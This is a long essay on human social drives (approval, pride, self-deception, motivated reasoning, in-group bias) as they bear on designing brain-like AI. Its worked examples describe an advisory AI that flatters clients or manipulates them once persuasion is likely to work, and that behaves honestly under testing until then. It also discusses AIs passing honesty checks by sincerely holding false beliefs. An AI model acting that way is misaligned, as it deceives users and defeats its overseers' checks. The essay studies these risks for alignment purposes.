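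On this account, people follow norms because they want to please particular people. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy the clothes of seventeen-year-olds and ignore the views of forty-year-olds, who have far more power over them. Norm enforcement is harder to explain. A reader objected that approval can sustain a custom of punishing liars but cannot start it, since nobody would admire the first person to punish one. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who spoil things for them, that onlookers learn to read anger at something as a sign of what a person values, and that anger at liars then becomes a way to look honest.

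Pride comes from imagining other people's admiration. The thought of a friend's admiration gives a little of the pleasure of receiving it, just as the word "spider" can set off a little of the fear that a spider causes. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may get this small reward thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, and he now suspects that as he enjoys each paragraph, he is dimly imagining that person enjoying it.

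Byrnes calls his disagreement with the prestige theory minor, because the two accounts predict much the same behaviour. If you bring a friend good news, she is happy now and will probably think better of you later, and it hardly matters which of these you were after. But the accounts come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Situation | If prestige is the real goal | If Approval Reward is the real source |
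|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever find out | There is no reason to behave well | Some reluctance to misbehave remains, at least for a while |
| The admirer is imaginary or dead | The admiration is worthless | The admiration can still feel good |
| Everyone receives equal praise | The praise is worth little | The praise should feel about as good as ever |

Ordinary experience favours Byrnes in the first two cases. People hesitate to do wrong even in secret, much as they feel uneasy sitting on a sealed box with a large spider in it, and some try to live as Jesus or a fictional hero would wish. A defender of the prestige theory could reply that private virtue is good practice for public virtue. The last case counts against Byrnes. In *Striving for superiority*, an experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. *Social comparison affects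 reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007) found a similar sensitivity to rank in pairs of people who earned money for the same task in neighbouring scanners. Approval Reward contains no term for how well others are doing. Byrnes could perhaps say that admirers have limited attention, so praise for everyone leaves less praise for you, but he would need to add that to the theory.

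Questionnaires raise another difficulty for a single mechanism. According to *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, the psychologist Steven Reiss and a colleague listed status, approval and honour as three of sixteen separate basic motives. Byrnes can answer, as he does for compassion and the wish for admiration, that one reward may develop into several adult motives. If so, questionnaires given to adults are weak evidence for or against a single mechanism.

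### An AI that wants approval

Suppose a programmer copies Approval Reward into an AI that advises small businesses. A client shows it a plan for a second restaurant, and the plan has a serious flaw. The AI can point out the flaw, praise the plan, or work on the client's judgement until he trusts whatever it tells him. The following figures, all invented, give the client's approval of the AI today and a year later:

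- If the AI corrects him honestly, he is annoyed today (−2) and grateful in a year (+6), for a total of 4.
- If it flatters him, he is delighted today (+5) and resentful when the restaurant loses money (−4), for a total of 1.
- If it manipulates him, he is fairly pleased today (+3). In a year he either adores it (+9) or has found it out and is furious (−11).

Let *p* be the chance that the manipulation works. Its expected total is 3 + 9*p* − 11(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 8.

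| Chance that manipulation works | Honesty | Flattery | Manipulation | Most total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 | 1 | −6 | Honesty |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 1 | 2 | Honesty |
| 70 per cent | 4 | 1 | 6 | Manipulation |
| 95 per cent | 4 | 1 | 11 | Manipulation |

An AI that cares only about today's approval will flatter him at any level of skill, because 5 is more than 3 or −2. An AI that cares about the total will be honest until *p* passes 60 per cent, and then it will manipulate him. It could therefore be honest through years of testing and start manipulating people once it became more persuasive, without any change in its motive. Byrnes draws the same distinction in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He expects a desire for immediate approval to lead to sycophancy and a desire for eventual approval to lead to brainwashing.

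Human advisers have the same incentives, but few can count on deceiving a client for years. The desire for approval keeps people of similar power fairly honest because they can catch and shame each other. A far more capable AI would be much harder to catch. Byrnes also imagines it altering human brains so that they could feel more adoration than any person ever has. That would increase the reward for manipulation, which would already be more likely to succeed.

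### Two paths to pride

Byrnes still sees a use for approval, because it also produces pride, which can restrain people when no one is watching. The result depends on which qualities the AI takes pride in. He describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, Bob admires friends who admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to please his friends. On the "desire-first" path, Bob starts out loving wine. He comes to admire other people who love it, and so he enjoys picturing himself as one of them.

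An AI on the person-first path would want the approval of someone its programmers had chosen, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. Hugh values honesty but cannot observe it directly, so he sometimes approves of false answers that he believes as well as true ones. In both cases, the AI has made a good impression on him. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how things seem to him. Byrnes therefore expects this path to produce an AI with an ordinary desire for status, which would lie or cheat for Hugh's approval.

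For the desire-first path, Byrnes would start by giving the AI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and later take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes believes something like this happened to him. At first he thought he was honest because he feared being caught in a lie. But he noticed that he dreads being caught even by people who would not mind the lie, and that he will annoy someone by contradicting them in public if he is sure he is right. He concluded that he cares mainly about living up to his picture of himself.

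In the restaurant example, suppose the AI takes pride in being honest and loses 10 points whenever it deceives the client, whether or not he finds out. Manipulation is then worth at most 12 − 10 = 2, so honesty, at 4, is always better. If the AI takes pride only in seeming honest, it loses the 10 points only when he catches it. Manipulation is then worth 30*p* − 18, which overtakes honesty once *p* passes about 73 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without pride. Pride in being honest can also fail if the rewards for manipulation are large enough. An AI that could make the client's later adoration worth 100 instead of 9 would still gain from manipulating him after losing the 10 points. To prevent this, pride in honesty would have to rule out deception altogether, or the points lost would have to increase with the temptation.

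A love of understanding may also not lead to honesty with others. A skilled fraudster hates being confused and enjoys knowing exactly how things stand, including what his victims believe. Byrnes acknowledges that almost any capable agent would want to avoid confusion. Honesty therefore depends on the step from enjoying the truth to taking pride in sharing it, and he is unsure how that step works. He once thought it relied on mistakenly assuming that other people share one's tastes, which a very intelligent AI would presumably stop doing. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which might last longer, but he has not worked out the details. His main evidence is his own temperament. He would still keep some desire for approval from real people, since the AI has to share its findings with somebody, and he hopes this desire would also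 bring some respect for what people want. The wider plan is to build an AI that seeks the truth and tells people what it finds. Byrnes writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

### How status seeking could reach an AI

If engineers copy Approval Reward, they will probably copy status seeking with it. Unlike the makers of an emulation, the programmers of a brain-like AI would have to add the reward deliberately, but they might well do so because, on Byrnes's account, it also makes people helpful and considerate. Nobody has shown how to get the helpfulness without the flattery, and the desire-first path is so far only a suggestion about how it might happen.

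An AI with no innate drive for status could still learn to want it. The human evidence makes this likely wherever people decide which systems to use, fund or shut down, because a good reputation would then bring an AI much of what it brings a person. Henrich and Gil-White's explanation of flattery, that people flatter experts in order to learn from them, applies less well to an AI that can learn skills from books. An AI that had merely learned to value its reputation would not be hurt by a stranger's insult or fight over something trivial. But it would also have no pride to keep it honest in private, and if it stopped needing people's good opinion, it would have no reason to earn it.

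## Self-deception and motivated reasoning

People who want admiration often come to believe that they deserve it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people steer their thinking towards a conclusion they would welcome. A novelist who rereads her one good review and skims the bad ones may overrate her book simply because praise is pleasant. The other explanation is strategic self-deception, in which people hold a false belief because it helps them persuade others. In that case, the novelist overrates her book because conviction helps her sell it, and she would judge it more soberly if she had nobody to convince.

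Motivated reasoning in an AI may need only a reward that influences what the system pays attention to, but strategic self-deception needs a mechanism that produces false beliefs when they would help to persuade somebody.

### Why a liar might do better to believe the lie

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Suppose a man is selling a car with a failing gearbox. If he knows about the fault, he has to keep in mind both the truth and what he tells buyers, and the effort may show in his voice or hesitations. Buyers who notice will walk away. If he sincerely believes the gearbox is sound, he has no lie to conceal, and he will look less guilty when it breaks. Natural selection could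 therefore favour self-deception, as long as the benefits of deceiving others outweigh the harm from holding false beliefs.

The theory assumes that listeners are good at catching liars. In laboratory studies, people spot lies only slightly more often than chance, so a conscious liar may run little risk of being caught. Trivers's defenders reply that a suspicious spouse or an experienced recruiter does better than a stranger in a laboratory. Believing the lie can also harm the liar. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American for *Living a Lie* that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The benefits also seem to depend on which trait people overrate. A study that followed 894 high-school boys for two years found that those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular, but overrating their intelligence didn't seem to help.

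### Do people deceive themselves when it pays?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, with payments that rewarded honest estimates. The future persuaders gave an average of 62.0 per cent and the others 57.8. The difference was barely significant, and only if one very pessimistic person in the second group was included. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 per cent against 54.4.

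Since half of the participants finished in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged 50 per cent. People with nobody to persuade were therefore overconfident by almost eight percentage points in the first experiment and by more than four in the second. The prospect of persuading somebody accounts for about a third of the persuaders' overconfidence in the first experiment and somewhat more than half in the second.

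The experimenters also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave each persuader a hint about the result that was right three times out of four, so chance made some people more confident and others less. Each persuader then spoke one sentence to each interviewer, stating a probability of having reached the top two. For every extra point of private confidence, the interviewers' estimates rose by about a third of a point, partly because of the number they heard and partly because of the speaker's manner. If Trivers is right, sincere belief should help even more against people trained to spot lies. The experimenters tried to test this, but too few of the persuaders who faced trained interviewers received a wrong hint.

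Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, ran a related online experiment with 600 people. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions, then, in either order, estimated how well they had done and wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well. Those who wrote the essay first thought they had beaten 72.9 per cent of the other participants, compared with 69.8 per cent for those who made the estimate first, although the two groups had almost the same scores. But writing the essay may itself have made people more confident, in which case the extra confidence would be a side effect of persuasion rather than a preparation for it.

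Some participants could also choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. The essay-first group had been right on 80 per cent of the questions they picked, and the estimate-first group on 67 per cent. The essay-first group's choice was fairly representative, since they had answered about 79 per cent of the whole test correctly. The gap arose mainly because people who wanted an accurate estimate checked the hard questions, rather than because the essay-first group sought good news. The essay writers clearly favoured questions they had got right only in a smaller laboratory version with 100 students. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues report "suggestive" evidence that overconfidence made the essays more persuasive.

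The largest test took place outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side, with a gap of about 7 points between the two sides on a 100-point scale. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the gap. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data in several ways and confirmed the result, although they found that only speakers in favour of a motion had clearly changed their minds.

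The effect was about a fifth as large as in comparable laboratory studies, though some of those results may be exaggerated. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest attempt to reproduce a classic related effect, in which people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion come to share the opposing one.

Debaters also have nothing to hide, since the judges know that sides are assigned at random, so Trivers's explanation fits them poorly. Schwardmann and colleagues found a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Debaters spend their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side and then don't allow for that imbalance. Conviction may still have been useful, because speakers whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher.

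### Good news and bad news

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in 1990. She argued that people want to see themselves as objective, so they accept a welcome conclusion only if they can find a justification that might convince a neutral observer. But their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use to build that justification. In one of her experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but men's opinions of it did not depend on how much coffee they drank.

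It is harder to show that people learn less from bad news than from good news. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of 80 misfortunes, such as burglary and Alzheimer's disease, told them how common each one was, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the stated rate was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Sharot's group concluded that people take in good news more readily.

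Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that perfectly rational people could produce the same pattern. Suppose a slim non-smoker thinks that 40 per cent of people get a certain disease but that her own risk is only 10 per cent. She then learns that the true average is 30 per cent. This is good news, because the disease is rarer than she thought, and by Bayes' rule her estimate of her own risk should fall to about 7 per cent. But Sharot's method counts it as bad news, because 30 is more than 10, so her sensible revision looks like a failure to accept bad news. If many people rightly think they are safer than average, cases like hers will make people in general seem to ignore bad news.

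Sharot and a colleague replied in 2017 that the bias remained when they corrected for confounds. In 2022, members of Shah's group found the same lopsided pattern for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism cannot be the cause. This makes the original method hard to trust, whether or not the bias exists. Studies that give people feedback on their intelligence or looks avoid some of these problems, but their results also conflict. Soldà and colleagues cite two that found a stronger response to good news, and note that later ones sometimes found no difference or the opposite.

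Motivated reasoning may be more consistent about politics than about oneself. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports more consistent bias in Americans' political beliefs than in their beliefs about their own performance. This makes sense if being wrong about oneself tends to be harmful, while a voter's mistaken view of the economy does that voter almost no harm.

### Could genes make people wrong about one fact?

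Byrnes accepts that motivated reasoning is real and important, but he rejects the idea of strategic self-deception. He is replying in part to Robin Hanson, who holds that people's ignorance of why they laugh needs a special explanation, since they know why they flinch. Byrnes answers that people start out ignorant of everything, and that the purpose of laughter is harder to work out than the purpose of flinching.

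Byrnes adds that genes could not have hidden the answer anyway. He compares the task to editing the training code for an image classifier so that the finished classifier is wrong about the shape of a Toyota Camry's tyres and about nothing else. The classifier starts from random values and learns from pictures you do not control. Byrnes says that no edit will work, because the code specifies how the classifier learns, not where its knowledge of tyres will end up. On his account, genes have the same problem with the cortex. The argument depends on his rejection of evolved modularity, because an inborn module for understanding other people could come with an error already in it.

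This is a strong argument against a gene for misunderstanding laughter. It is weaker against overconfidence, because genes would not have to specify a particular false belief. They could make it pleasant to think of oneself as admired, which Byrnes already believes they do. Each person would then tend to adopt whatever flattering belief was available, so a footballer would overrate his passing and a professor her lectures. If expecting an audience makes the thought of admiration more vivid, people will also become more confident just before they have to persuade someone. That would produce Schwardmann and van der Weele's result even if the brain never calculates whether deception would help.

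A defender of Trivers could accept all this and say that the general bias survived because it made our ancestors more persuasive. That may well be true, but an engineer would then have to avoid copying a general preference for flattering thoughts, because there would be no separate mechanism for self-deception to leave out.

Experimenters could separate the two accounts by paying people to convince others that they had done badly. Strategic self-deception would make these people underrate themselves, whereas a taste for flattery would not. Schwardmann and van der Weele paid people only for looking good, as did Soldà's group. The debaters come closest to this test, since many of the statements they came to believe were about matters such as European migration and flattered nobody. This suggests that the bias can favour anything a person currently has reason to want. It also fits Byrnes's observation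 that small children who want help can put on a dramatic show of being unable to pick up a bowl, and that adults who want to fail hide it better, including from themselves.

### How reward can distort beliefs

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes asks why people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. He answers that the brain's model of the world learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its mistakes, so seeing an empty wallet corrects the model, however disappointing it is. Reward does not train these predictions directly, but it does influence where people look, what they read and how long they stay with a thought. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent cannot simply decide to, but he can search for news about violent socialists and read the first fifty stories. Those stories will then shift his model of the world towards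 that belief.

Motivated reasoning also happens within a single train of thought. If you want to open a coconut, you keep the pleasant idea of an open coconut in mind, and this keeps you looking for a way to do it. If you look for ways your own design might fail, you have to keep an unpleasant idea in mind, so you are likely to stop early. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations assign the search for flaws in a plan to a separate "red team", whose members want it to fail.

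In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that vision must be mostly immune to reward. If bad experiences could train the visual cortex, people would learn not to see lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. But turning your head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, and reward does train actions. Alexander compares this to people who suspect that they owe tax and so never open their accounts. He suggests that reward may also act directly on some of the circuits that form beliefs. A reader quoted in his *Highlights From The Comments* objected that the brain learns an accurate map of what is good and bad, then moves towards the better parts. Even on this view, people would avoid opening their accounts, because doing so is unpleasant in the short run.

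None of this requires human drives. Suppose an AI that orders stock for a chain of shops has chosen a new supplier. It can read a file of complaints about the supplier or leave the file closed, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance that the file reveals a serious problem. If it finds a problem, it loses 10 points at once because it has to redo the plan. If it misses one, it loses 40 points when the deliveries fail. Its average loss is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3 points if it reads the file and 0.3 × 40 = 12 points if it doesn't, but the larger loss comes later, and the AI multiplies future losses by 0.9 for each step of delay.

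| Steps until deliveries fail | Expected cost of reading | Expected cost of not reading | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7.1 | Reads the file |
| 10 | 3 | 4.2 | Reads the file |
| 20 | 3 | 1.5 | Leaves it closed |
| Never, because someone else bears the loss | 3 | 0 | Leaves it closed |

So far the AI is only avoiding information. Suppose that it instead reads three glowing testimonials on the supplier's website and treats them as if they came from customers chosen at random. If a good supplier's customers are twice as likely as a bad supplier's to write such a testimonial, the AI's estimate of the risk falls from 30 per cent to about 5. Every testimonial may be genuine, but almost any supplier could find three happy customers, so the estimate should hardly have moved. Like the debaters, the AI has not allowed for how it got its evidence.

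The example also fits Byrnes's observation that hardly anyone reasons wishfully about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they will soon get wet if they are wrong. Political beliefs rarely have such prompt consequences for the person who holds them.

Byrnes describes one case that doesn't fit his account. A parent whose child is late home may imagine one disaster after another, although every thought is unpleasant. He explains this by involuntary attention, which keeps the parent's mind on the feeling of anxiety even when other thoughts would be more rewarding. The exception makes his account harder to refute, but it also suggests a remedy. Engineers could make an AI examine the weaknesses of its plans at fixed times, whether or not it expected to like the results.

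Engineers could also raise the stock-ordering AI's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99. It would then read the file unless the failure was nearly 140 steps away, though this would not help if someone else bore the loss. They could give the search for flaws to a second system rewarded for finding them, or have the AI record how it chose its evidence and correct for that choice. A commenter on *Valence & Beliefs* proposed training AIs whose main reward is success in forecasting tournaments. That would reward accuracy, at least on questions that somebody can eventually settle, but such an AI might also try to make the world easier to forecast.

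Byrnes identifies a second way for reward to affect beliefs, which these measures would not remove. He thinks the brain treats its sense of how good something is as another sensory input, and uses it to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may sincerely feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. An AI whose model of the world took the AI's reward as an input might likewise class a supplier as "reliable" partly because dealing with that supplier had been rewarding.

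### What people know about their own reasons

If people deceive themselves strategically, their own accounts of why they act are suspect. Byrnes rejects this theory, so he thinks such accounts are harder to dismiss, such as when someone says she isn't trying to impress anybody. But people can be wrong about their reasons without having any motive to be wrong.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and give whatever reason seems plausible.

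In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in no more than about a quarter of cases. When they missed it, they often explained their preference with confidence, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

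People gain nothing by misunderstanding why they prefer the stockings on the right, so these results support Byrnes's claim that ignorance of oneself is the normal condition and needs no special explanation. They also cast doubt on his reliance on introspection. His belief that he is honest out of pride and not from fear of being caught rests largely on his own account of his motives, and the shoppers were sure of their own accounts but mistaken. However, the experiments concern trivial choices, and people may understand their reasons better when they have thought hard about a decision. Anyone who hopes to supervise a human-like AI by asking about its motives needs to know whether it would explain them any better than people do.

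### Which kind an AI would acquire

Motivated reasoning is the more likely of the two. A whole brain emulation would have it from the start, along with all of the original person's false beliefs. In a brain-like AI it could arise again through learning, because any system that uses reward to choose what to think about has the same loophole. Byrnes expects future AI to have it, though he suspects it may not matter much. Leaving out human social drives would change which conclusions the AI favoured but would not prevent motivated reasoning. An AI without Approval Reward would be tempted to think well of its suppliers, whereas a copy of that drive would tempt it to think well of itself. Language models might also pick up the habit from human writing.

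An AI modelled on the human mind is unlikely to inherit a drive for strategic self-deception, since there is little evidence that people have a separate drive for it. The behaviour could still arise through competition. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* discusses what would happen if developers could reliably check whether an AI was reporting its beliefs honestly. An AI that sincerely held a false belief about its own conduct would pass the check and still mislead people, so selection could favour it.

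Byrnes's source-code argument applies less strongly to AI than to people. Human genes build a new cortex for every child, and what the parents learned is lost unless they teach it, whereas developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned. If one version in a thousand happened to hold a false belief about its own motives that reassured its testers, they might choose that version and copy it, including the false belief. They wouldn't need to know where in the network the belief was.

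## In-group bias and the boundaries of concern

The debaters who came to believe their side's case had joined that side by chance only minutes earlier. People favour members of their own group just as readily, even when the group is new and nearly meaningless. This in-group bias raises two separate worries about an AI modelled on people. The AI might divide the world into insiders and outsiders as we do, and it might count humans as outsiders.

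### Groups that mean nothing

In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to find out how little it takes to make people favour a group. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes one experiment in which 64 boys aged 14 and 15, from one Bristol school, estimated numbers of dots. The experimenters then divided them into groups, supposedly based on their estimates. In another experiment it describes, 48 boys joined a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group" after an exercise about the two painters. The experimenters had actually assigned them at random.

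Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and their groups, and he could not give himself anything. He had to choose from a fixed list of pairs, now called a Tajfel matrix. One well-known matrix has thirteen pairs, including these three:

| Points for own group | Points for other group | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
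| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

As *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* explains, such lists can separate a wish for equal shares, for the most money for one's own group, for the largest total, and for the biggest lead over the other group. In this matrix, a boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group would choose 19 for it and 25 for the other group, while a boy who wanted the biggest lead would choose 7 and 1, giving his own group 12 fewer points. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that the size of the total made no significant difference to the boys' choices. Profit for their own group did, but the wish for a lead was the clearest influence.

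This looks like spite, though the experiment's design may exaggerate it. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of famous results in social psychology, points out that participants could not take need, merit or past favours into account, and that the matrices drew attention to the contrast between the groups. With no other basis for choosing, the boys may have assumed they were supposed to compete.

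They may also have expected other members of their group to favour them in return. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a partial replication by Toshio Yamagishi's research group. Some participants would receive whatever others allocated to them, as in the original study, while the rest would receive a fixed payment. Only those who depended on others' allocations favoured their own group. If people simply liked members of their own group better, the fixed payment should have made no difference.

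### Favour or hostility?

In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many experiments in which people could give something up to help others. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If generosity follows a bell curve, someone dealing with an insider will be more generous than someone dealing with an outsider about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations in games where each player's result depended on the other's choice, but 0.19 in games without that dependence, such as those where one player decides how much to give. The expectation of favours in return therefore seems to explain much of the bias, but not all of it.

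Researchers can distinguish favour towards insiders from hostility towards outsiders by adding strangers who belong to neither group. People show favour if they treat insiders better than these strangers and outsiders the same, and hostility if they treat outsiders worse. The 2014 analysis supported the favour explanation. This is reassuring about human nature, but favour alone can still seriously harm outsiders, for example when they need a job or a kidney.

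Groups also matter more when their members spend time together. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes a study of Swiss army recruits assigned to platoons at random. After weeks of living together, the recruits cooperated more with members of their own platoon, even though the platoons had not competed. In a follow-up, members of real platoons cooperated more than members of random groups who had never met.

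### Brains, hormones and race

In 2010, Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues looked for in-group bias in the brain. They scanned male football fans who watched a supporter of either their own team or a rival team receive painful shocks. Participants could help the other man by taking half of the pain themselves. The anterior insula, a region that is also active when people are in pain themselves, predicted helping within the group: participants in whom it responded more strongly to a fellow supporter's pain were more likely to help him. When the man supported the rival team, participants with more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, were less likely to help.

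The second result fits Byrnes's account, in which a rival's pain is rewarding when the friend-or-enemy sign is negative. But the striatum also responds to events that are important without being rewarding, the sample was small, and football rivalry encourages gloating. The experiment shows that group membership can change how a brain responds to suffering, but not which part of that response is innate.

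An engineer should not assume that in-group bias depends on a single chemical, such as the hormone oxytocin, that a brain-like AI could do without. De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray were more generous to their own group in a money game, but no more hostile to the other group unless it posed a threat. A year later the same laboratory reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour Dutch people more. Other oxytocin research has since replicated poorly. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the field's best-known experiment, in which the hormone had seemed to increase trust in strangers, with more than 600 people and found no such effect. That experiment did not involve rival groups, so De Dreu's findings could still be right, but they are weak evidence until other laboratories repeat them on a similar scale.

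There is better evidence that people can change how they sort others into groups. In 2001 Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked whether people notice race for its own sake or because it sometimes indicates who is allied with whom. They showed participants photographs of black and white men from two racially mixed basketball teams, each with a remark from a quarrel between the teams, and then asked them to recall who had said what. Their mistakes revealed how they had sorted the men, because people tend to confuse members of the same category. When only the remarks indicated the teams, participants mostly confused men of the same race. When the teams also wore different colours, less than four minutes of exposure was enough for participants to confuse teammates much more often and men of the same race much less.

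Tooby and Cosmides argue that our ancestors rarely travelled far enough to meet people of another race, so evolution could not have prepared us to sort people by race, though it could have prepared us to track alliances by any visible sign that worked. In later memory experiments by David Pietraszewski with the same two researchers, signs of cooperation reduced sorting by race but not by sex. These experiments didn't measure how people treat each other, so they don't show that such signs would end discrimination in areas like housing. But if this account is even partly right, people have a general readiness to look for sides and learn most of the particular sides from experience.

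### Bias among simple programs

Computer simulations show how easily group bias can evolve without human psychology. In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated simple agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours. An ethnocentric agent helped only its own colour, a humanitarian helped everyone, and an egoist helped nobody. The agents had no memory and could not recognise individuals.

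In each round, every agent started with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour reduced that chance by 1 percentage point and raised the neighbour's by 3. Agents then reproduced into empty squares next to them, with rare mutations, and each agent had a 10 per cent chance of dying. New agents with random traits also arrived from outside. If a blue ethnocentric agent has a single neighbour, the results are:

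| Neighbour | Change for the blue agent | Change for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ethnocentric | +2 | +2 |
| Red ethnocentric | 0 | 0 |
| Red humanitarian | +3 | −1 |
| Blue egoist | −1 | +3 |

Suppose that a patch of blue ethnocentric agents borders a patch of red humanitarians, and that each agent on the border has two neighbours of each colour. The blue agent gains 2 points from each blue neighbour and 3 from each red one, so its chance of reproducing rises to 12 + 4 + 6 = 22 per cent. The red agent gains 2 from each red neighbour but loses 1 to each blue one, so its chance rises only to 12 + 4 − 2 = 14 per cent, and the blue patch will tend to spread.

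Egoists do well at first among ethnocentric agents of their own colour, because they accept help and give none. But their offspring settle beside them and don't help one another. Once a patch of red egoists has formed, its members on a similar border with ethnocentric blues have only the basic 12 per cent chance of reproducing, while the blues have 12 + 4 = 16 per cent. Competition between colours therefore limits the cheating within each colour. By the end of Hammond and Axelrod's runs, about three-quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

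Their result depends on where the agents live and how far they move. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* adds mobility to the simulation and finds that ethnocentrism thrives when agents seldom move. It also finds less hostility to outsiders in real places where people often move house. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that even more cooperation evolves when the simulation has no groups, so cooperation did not require discrimination. Agents that mostly meet their relatives can do well by helping whoever is nearby.

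Hammond and Axelrod's agents never attack anyone. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 agents each to explain war. Each agent was either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. Only agents that were both altruistic and hostile, which Choi and Bowles call parochial altruists, would fight.

Altruism and hostility both lower an agent's own payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but the whole group shares that benefit, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A hostile agent misses out on peaceful exchange, which can be worth up to 0.026 to a tolerant one. Fighters also risk death. Within any group, selfish and tolerant agents should therefore leave more offspring.

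But war changes which groups survive. Suppose half the members of one group are fighters and 40 per cent are tolerant, while 30 per cent of a second group are fighters and 60 per cent are tolerant. Their encounter is hostile unless tolerance prevails on both sides, so the chance of hostility is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76 per cent. The chance that a hostile encounter leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, here 20 per cent. In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles give the stronger group a 60 per cent chance of winning such a war; otherwise it is a draw. In either case, 14 per cent of the fighters die. If the stronger group wins, half of the other group's remaining members also die and are replaced by children of the winners, many of whom inherit the traits of fighters.

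The simulated population was either peaceful or warlike most of the time. In peaceful periods, about 4 per cent of agents were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of encounters between groups were hostile. In warlike periods, two-thirds of agents were parochial altruists and three-quarters of encounters were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations. War killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each warlike generation, less than a third of one estimate for early human societies, so the result does not depend on an implausible amount of killing.

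Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found genes like the ones in their simulation, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. Their model does fit an experiment in Papua New Guinea, where people punished ungenerous outsiders more severely than ungenerous insiders when the victim belonged to the punisher's own language group.

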